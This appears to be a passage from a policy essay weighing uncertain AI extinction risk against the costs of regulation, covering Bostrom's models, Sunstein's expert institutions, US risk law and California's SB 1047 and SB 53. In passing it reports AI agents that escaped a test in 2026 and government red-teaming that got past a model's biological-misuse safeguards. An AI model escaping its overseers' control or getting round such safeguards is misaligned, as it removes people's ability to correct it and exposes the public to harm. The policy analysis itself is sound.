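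The rule seems to need a probability that nobody has. Price and Connelly do not claim that the danger is large, but they answer, in effect, that the lack of a probability counts against dismissing it. Ignoring the danger safely would require showing that its probability is below the limit, which they say no adequate scientific discussion has come close to doing.

The best-known objection to this kind of reasoning is Pascal's mugging, a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest seems worth more than the wallet. If a large enough outcome can outweigh any improbability, then anyone can justify any demand by imagining a terrible enough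 disaster. An opponent of AI laws might say that people who warn of extinction are doing this.

One reply draws on Price and Connelly's other advice, that decision-makers should listen to experts even when the message is unwelcome. They point out that many leading AI scientists have given this warning. The victim in Bostrom's story, by contrast, has only the word of a stranger who wants his money. The probability is also much higher for AI than in that story. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about the chance of tossing eight heads in a row, and insurers deal with smaller risks every day.

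This reply works against anyone who accepts the experts' estimates as roughly right, but not against a sceptic who thinks they are worthless and the real chance might be one in a trillion. The sceptic cannot show that the chance is that small, though, and the objection succeeds only if the probability really is tiny. The objection is stronger against arguments in which all future people count. Bostrom himself once wrote that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By that valuation, almost any law with a remote chance of helping would be justified.

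Price and Connelly's rule gives a government good reason to investigate AI and to require inexpensive precautions, but a pause costing $1 trillion a year needs further support. They borrow an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain so as not to send home the few whose hearts are failing. The tests are quick and cheap, but no hospital would operate on everyone with chest pain, even though some of them would benefit.

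### The cost of delay

Any benefits that a law postpones belong in C, and they could be much larger than what companies spend on compliance. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to estimate these benefits for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

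In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the same formula tolerates a risk of no more than 33 per cent.

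Few people would accept a 97 per cent chance of dying next year, whatever the prize. The formula also treats a 96 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 96 per cent of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Bostrom's more detailed models account for caution about large gambles, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and safety research, which makes waiting worthwhile if it reduces the danger fast enough. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years to study the finished system before releasing it.

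His figures for deaths during the wait look too high. In the models, everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year worldwide. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of several years, so the models overstate the harm of a short delay.

If superintelligence would end all deaths immediately, delaying it by a year would allow 62 million deaths that it would have prevented, or about 0.78 per cent of humanity. A one-year pause would then roughly break even if it reduced the total chance of extinction by 0.78 percentage points. If the pause removed a tenth of the risk, it would break even at a total risk of 7.8 per cent, which is between the median estimates that AI researchers gave in 2023 and in December 2024. If superintelligence would prevent only one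 death in ten, the same pause would break even at a total risk of 0.78 per cent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks the assumptions behind such sums. Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations to later work, so he treats extinction as the loss of eight billion lives and nothing more. Haggstrom, who has long written about AI risk and regards Bostrom as a major influence, finds this choice reckless. He adds that people care about more than how long and how well they live, and that most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and says Bostrom does not address the question of consent.

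Consent would not remove the conflict of interests Bostrom describes. An old or seriously ill person has less to lose from a failed launch and more to lose from a delay than a healthy 25-year-old. If a majority voted for a long pause, some of the minority would lose their only chance of a cure, if AI could have provided one.

The claim that delaying superintelligence would lose 62 million lives a year assumes that superintelligence would abolish ageing, and this assumption matters as much as the probability of extinction. Nobody has a reference class for the abolition of ageing, or a tested theory of how soon superintelligence would achieve it. An opponent of AI laws who dismisses forecasts of extinction as speculation therefore cannot treat those deaths as a known result of delay.

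### Uncertainty as an argument against restrictions

Contrary to Tokson, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the lack of a justified probability counts against restrictions. Tokson replies that their principle, which forbids limiting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, although Tokson admits that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

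Precaution alone cannot settle this dispute, because both sides can appeal to it. Sunstein observed in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so guarding against all of them would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". One person fears that AI will kill everyone without a law, while another fears that with the law a child will die of a disease AI would have cured. Neither can say how likely the feared outcome is.

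The size of the burden still gives some guidance. The $10 billion rule would cost each American about $29 a year, and the $1 trillion pause about $2,900. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification is reasonable when a government wants to take $2,900 from everyone because of a danger it cannot measure. The demand is much less persuasive at $29, which the rule might save by preventing ordinary crime. So P4 may well be true of a long pause but false of a modest rule, and a critic who asserts it of AI laws in general claims to know both the probability of the danger and the effect of each law.

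A government can also spend money on finding out more. Bostrom modelled a developer who does not know how dangerous a finished system is but can test it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. The best policy in that model is to release the system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, with no fixed release date. The tests are too crude to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but they can usually identify a system that is clearly terrible. Bostrom adds that their value depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

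## Giving the decision to experts: the proposed institutions applied to AI

The tests in Bostrom's model are useful only if someone has the authority to act on the results. According to P5, that authority should belong to experts whom the government shields from public fear. Breyer, Kuran and Sunstein proposed institutions for this purpose, but they had in mind hazards that regulators could study, such as chemicals and waste dumps.

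### The proposed institutions

Breyer wanted a small group of expert civil servants who could move money from minor risks to major ones. Kuran and Sunstein liked the idea and suggested that a "Breyer Group" might also publish its rankings of risks and recommend changes to laws and budgets. Unlike Breyer, they thought that judging a risk is not purely technical, so a democracy may sometimes be right to depart from the experts' rankings.

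They proposed a congressional committee that would rank risks of every kind, publicize spending on the wrong ones and draft laws to correct it. Its hearings would slow a cascade so that Congress could act "when the iron is cold".

Such a committee could not rank AI against other risks without first deciding whose forecast to believe. Suppose it treated existential catastrophe as the death of everyone and spread the risk evenly up to 2100. The sceptical side's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration would then imply an average of about 5,000 American deaths a year, far fewer than road accidents cause. The concerned side's estimate would imply about 870,000, more than heart disease causes.

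Kuran and Sunstein also wanted Congress to require some form of cost-benefit analysis as a "common-sensical brake" on hasty rules. They proposed strengthening the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, so that it could set priorities, check alarming studies, and look at how other countries handled the same risks.

But an office in the White House is not insulated from politics. Kuran and Sunstein noted that Reagan and the first President Bush used OIRA to make agencies reconsider inefficient rules, while President Clinton emphasized this less. Circular A-4, the instructions for cost-benefit analysis, has also changed with the president. The 2003 version told agencies to discount future benefits at 3 and 7 per cent a year. The Biden administration lowered the rate to 2 per cent in 2023, and the Trump administration went back to the 2003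 version in 2025. Preventing $1 billion of damage 50 years from now is worth about $370 million today at 2 per cent, but only $34 million at 7 per cent. An election can therefore reduce the estimated value of an AI safety rule's long-term benefits by a factor of about eleven without any new evidence about AI.

They also proposed peer review, in which outside scientists examine the evidence behind a rule. They thought it might have contained the scares over Love Canal and Alar early. In a footnote, however, they warned that scientists may hide their doubts if their names are public, and may have agendas of their own. They added that when events are especially hard to predict, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than ordinary people, who realize how little they know. This is a problem for P5, since extinction by AI is about as hard to predict as anything. Reviewers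 could still check whether someone had tested an AI system properly.

Kuran and Sunstein also proposed a public website that would list risks with their probabilities, or with a range where the exact figure was unknown. They hoped that an independent body, similar to the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, would run it. Where scientists disagreed, the site would give the arguments on both sides. It would also publish anonymous and non-anonymous surveys side by side, to reveal any gap between what people thought and what they were willing to say. For AI, these paired surveys might be the most useful part. A range of 0.12 to 20 per cent would not tell readers whether they were too frightened, but the surveys could show whether researchers were hiding or exaggerating their fear.

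By 2002 Sunstein had less faith in publishing figures. He wrote in *Probability Neglect* that a government is unlikely to calm people by stressing that a danger is improbable, and that disclosing a minute risk may cause distress without helping anyone make a decision. He thought the best approach might be to change the subject and let time pass. That is reasonable advice about shark attacks, but officials who followed it on AI would be discouraging discussion of a danger they could not show to be small.

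The most aggressive measure Kuran and Sunstein considered was the product disparagement law, which lets producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about perishable food. Twelve states had passed one, and Texas beef producers had sued the talk show host Oprah Winfrey and lost. Kuran and Sunstein thought such laws at least as likely to do good as harm. A version for AI would apply to few people, because someone who sincerely predicts extinction is not lying. But the mere possibility of a lawsuit might stop knowledgeable people from discussing real dangers, as Kuran and Sunstein recognized, and in AI many of those people work for the companies that could sue them.

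### Fear as a cost

Sunstein rejected the pure versions of both the technocratic and populist views as "far too simple". He wrote that governments should respond to people's "reflective values, not to their blunders". He wanted legislatures to delegate many decisions to specialists, but thought a democratic society could overrule them if its values justified doing so.

Sunstein counted the harm done by fear itself as a cost, and that harm can spread through an economy. The scare over mad cow disease, for example, caused several billion dollars in losses. Even so, his presumption was that governments should not regulate in response to groundless fear unless the fear had produced a strong political movement and information had failed to calm it.

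This only weakly supports AI laws at present, because few voters treat AI as a top issue. A modest AI law also could not calm people by visibly removing the danger.

### Remote dangers in American law

American courts have had to decide how likely a harm must be before an agency may regulate it. In 1980 the Supreme Court reviewed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) workplace limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. OSHA had argued that it only needed to show that benzene caused cancer, but the Court's leading opinion, which four justices supported in whole or in part, required it to show a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not be enough, but one in a thousand might well be. OSHA later treated 1.64 in 1,000 as significant and suggested that 0.6 in 100,000 might be close to safe.

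The estimates for AI look surprisingly high by this standard. OSHA usually calculates risk over a working life of 45 years. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is spread evenly, the risk over 45 years is about 2.2 in 1,000, above the figure OSHA called significant. The sceptical side's estimate comes to about 0.7 in 1,000, which is less than half of OSHA's figure but more than 100 times the level OSHA thought might be close to safe.

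An agency would have more trouble defending the source of these estimates. Researchers can study cancer deaths among workers who have breathed benzene, but they have no comparable records for AI. The benzene opinion allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thought supported them, so an agency might cite the surveys of AI researchers. A company challenging the rule could answer with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody can justify any particular figure. If the judges agreed, they would strike down the rule without finding that AI was safe.

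Some laws also require an agency to balance costs against benefits. In 1991 an appeals court relied on one of these laws to throw out most of a federal ban on asbestos. By the EPA's own estimate, banning asbestos shingles would have cost $72 million to $106 million for each life saved. For an AI rule, an agency could only guess at that figure. These tests apply to agencies, so a legislature can pass an AI law without meeting them.

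The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. Until 1986, agencies that lacked important information had to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was. Environmental groups favoured this rule because a frightening worst case attracts attention even if it is unlikely. In one dispute, the worst case was that a development in Washington State would devastate a herd of mule deer.

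In 1986 the Reagan administration dropped the requirement and told agencies to study unlikely disasters only if real evidence supported them. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989. Sunstein considered it a rational way to protect against public overreaction, though he also thought worst-case analysis could draw attention to neglected problems. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, which had issued both the original requirement and the 1986 rule, withdrew all its regulations under the act and left agencies to follow their own procedures.

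Neither version would have governed a private company's release of an AI model, but both could serve as patterns for an AI rule. Under the older version, an agency would describe extinction and could add that nobody knew how likely it was. Under the 1986 version, it would first have to decide whether the danger rested on evidence or conjecture. The AI agents that escaped from a test in 2026 are evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, but the steps from there to extinction still rest on argument. An agency might therefore study loss of control and leave out extinction, which would be a reasonable compromise because most evidence about extinction would have to come from studying loss of control.

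### Agencies that do too little

Breyer worried about agencies that pursue small risks too far. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that agencies neglect the largest risks. He reports that no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment existed for preventing bioterrorism or for controlling hostile or misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers. Besides the psychological causes of this neglect, he mentions two political ones. Protection against catastrophe benefits people who do not pay for it, and voters do not reward politicians for preventing a disaster that may be half a century away. Shielding agencies from frightened voters would not solve either problem.

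Phillips-Robins therefore proposed adding guidance on catastrophic risks to Circular A-4. He also wanted principles against ignoring a risk just because its probability fell below some arbitrary threshold, and an executive order requiring agencies to send yearly reports to OIRA. The reports would contain expert estimates of each danger's probability and size, along with plans to reduce it, and would be intended partly to attract attention from Congress and the public. Kuran and Sunstein mainly wanted expert institutions to calm unjustified alarm, whereas Phillips-Robins would use them to create concern where he thinks there is too little.

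Unlike Tokson, he rejects maximin and wants agencies to use cost-benefit analysis even for extinction risks. Like Friedman, he thinks that people's choices imply probabilities, and he adds the "Dutch book" argument for stating them openly. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. They have spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever the weather. People need to keep their probabilities consistent to avoid such losses.

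Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, though. Someone who puts extinction at 1 per cent and survival at 99 is as consistent as someone who puts them at 40 and 60. The argument may show that an agency should choose a number, but not which number, and P3 requires a reliable one.

Phillips-Robins accepts that agencies should not rely on the numbers alone. When a result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, he wants officials to defend the policy in ordinary language as well. He thinks a claim to save ten lives may be plausible, but that a claim to save billions suggests a mistake in the calculation. An AI safety programme that justified its budget by the number of lives at stake would have to overcome that suspicion.

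### Values or blunders

Experts who know all the facts might still have no right to decide if the dispute is really about what kind of society people want. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) made this objection in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit their cultural outlook, a tendency they called cultural cognition. In their view, experts who apply cost-benefit analysis therefore correct mistakes but also separate the law from ordinary people's ideas of a good society.

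The dispute is partly about how emotion affects people's judgments of risk. Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, describes Sunstein's model of a person as an "irrational weigher", who tries to compare costs and benefits but lets emotion distort the result. Kahan prefers to model the person as a "cultural evaluator", who considers what it would mean for society to permit or forbid an activity, and whose emotions help her see which position fits her values. Someone who fears AI because she expects a few companies to gain power over everyone else may be a cultural evaluator, and correcting her estimate of deaths from AI would not address that fear.

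Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, added that cultural outlooks influence experts' assessments as well as the public's. If so, giving experts the decision replaces the public's values with theirs. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan did see one strong argument for Sunstein's programme, which is that technical language may let a society settle disputes about risk without an open fight over whose values the law endorses. This benefit depends on hiding what the fight is about, which is a strange goal for a democracy, though it may appeal to people who have watched a debate over gun control.

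In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of faulty reasoning, not an alternative to it. People who share an outlook share fears partly because they influence one another, as the neighbours in a cascade do. He thought it undemocratic for officials to neglect people's values, but not to ignore their factual errors. About ten years later, Kahan acknowledged in *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* that Sunstein's view had become the orthodox one in decision science.

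Sunstein's reply works better for Alar than for AI, where officials lack a reliable probability against which to check the public's beliefs.

Kahan's theory does not fit AI neatly either. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction in 2023, and a gap opened later. Cultural outlooks rarely change that fast, although AI's political meaning may have changed. Koçak and colleagues also found few basic disagreements about values among podcast guests. Kahan could answer that values influence what people accept as fact, so counting stated disagreements about values would miss most of the effect that values have.

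Some of the choices are about values even if Sunstein is right about the psychology. People have to decide how large a risk to accept for the chance of a cure, and how much to give up for people not yet born. An AI researcher has no special authority on either question.

### Was California's bill driven by fear?

SB 1047, the California bill that Tokson supported, is a good test of the claim that fear produces bad AI laws. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took an enormous amount of computing to train. Developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which it defined to include mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million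 of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill was based on an illusion of existential risk that a few think tanks had promoted. Other opponents, including OpenAI and Andreessen's firm, argued that it would slow innovation, harm developers who share their models freely, or interfere with a federal responsibility. Those objections don't depend on whether anyone is afraid. Many opponents had a financial interest in the outcome, as did Anthropic, which concluded after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

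LeCun's account of where the bill came from has some support. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, so people who fit Kuran and Sunstein's description of availability entrepreneurs helped to promote the bill. But its drafters do not seem to have ignored probability. The bill covered only the largest models, and applying its ban on "unreasonable" risk requires considering how likely the harm is. Most of the harms it named were also far smaller than extinction.

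Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because he thought the size of a model was a poor guide to its danger, since a small specialized model may be more dangerous than a large one doing routine work. He also thought the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He did not object that the fear was exaggerated, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

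Kuran and Sunstein list the executive veto among the constitution's protections against cascades because it reopens debate. Newsom's veto did so, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report is probably the closest that American AI lawmaking has come to the process P5 recommends. The experts gave no probability of catastrophe and said they were uncertain whether people who warned of the most extreme risks were right. They still recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks on companies' claims. Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, that September.

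| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | How far its value depends on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Little |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Hire an outside auditor | Every year | No | Somewhat |
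| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | Somewhat |
| Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Heavily |

In 2026 Illinois passed a law that brought back the audit requirement.

Most of the duties that survived in California cost little to meet and produce information. They are worth having across a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe, because a report about an AI system that broke into a hospital's computers is useful even if AI could never kill everyone. Whistleblower protection also encourages the people who know most about a danger to speak, which is the opposite of what a product disparagement law does.

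The case for audits depends more on the size of the danger. Suppose audits cost the whole industry $20 million a year. If American lives are valued as in the break-even calculation, the sceptical side's estimate implies an expected loss of about $66 billion a year, so audits would be worth their cost if they removed just 0.03 per cent of the risk. If the true risk were a thousand times smaller, they would have to remove 30 per cent of it, which is hard to believe. Their supporters would then have to rely on other benefits, such as better security.

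A ban on releasing certain models is the hardest duty to justify without a probability of harm, because it could delay valuable products for years. A ban is easier to defend when it targets specific dangers that experts can test for. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but it has no test for whether a model will end human life.

### Experts who measure

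Governments now get expert evidence on AI from several sources, none of which estimates the probability of extinction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and tries to get past their safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that finding a way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse had taken experts about 40 times as much effort as it had for a model released six months earlier. Other testers can check a measurement like this. It shows that safeguards can improve, but not how many people will try to defeat them or what would happen if they succeeded.

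The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, reviews AI safety research for governments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described a range of expert views on losing control of AI, from those who consider it implausible to those who consider it likely. It endorsed none of these views and made no policy recommendations.

Outside auditors have a narrower job, usually checking whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Many of the people best qualified for this job have worked for AI developers or hope to, so the neutral experts Breyer had in mind may be hard to find.

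Legislators can use test results to regulate AI without knowing the odds of extinction. They could require stronger security for any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Elected representatives would set the threshold for that capability and decide what should follow, and experts would test whether a model had reached it. Public fear might lead representatives to set the threshold too low, but companies could challenge it with test results instead of competing guesses about the odds of extinction.

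This is a much smaller role than P5 gives experts. Breyer wanted his group to have power to move money between risks, whereas the British institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It has relied largely on companies' voluntary cooperation to get access before release, so a developer that disliked its findings could refuse the next test. Shielding the testers from public opinion would not solve that problem, because they would need a legal right of access, which only elected legislators can give them.
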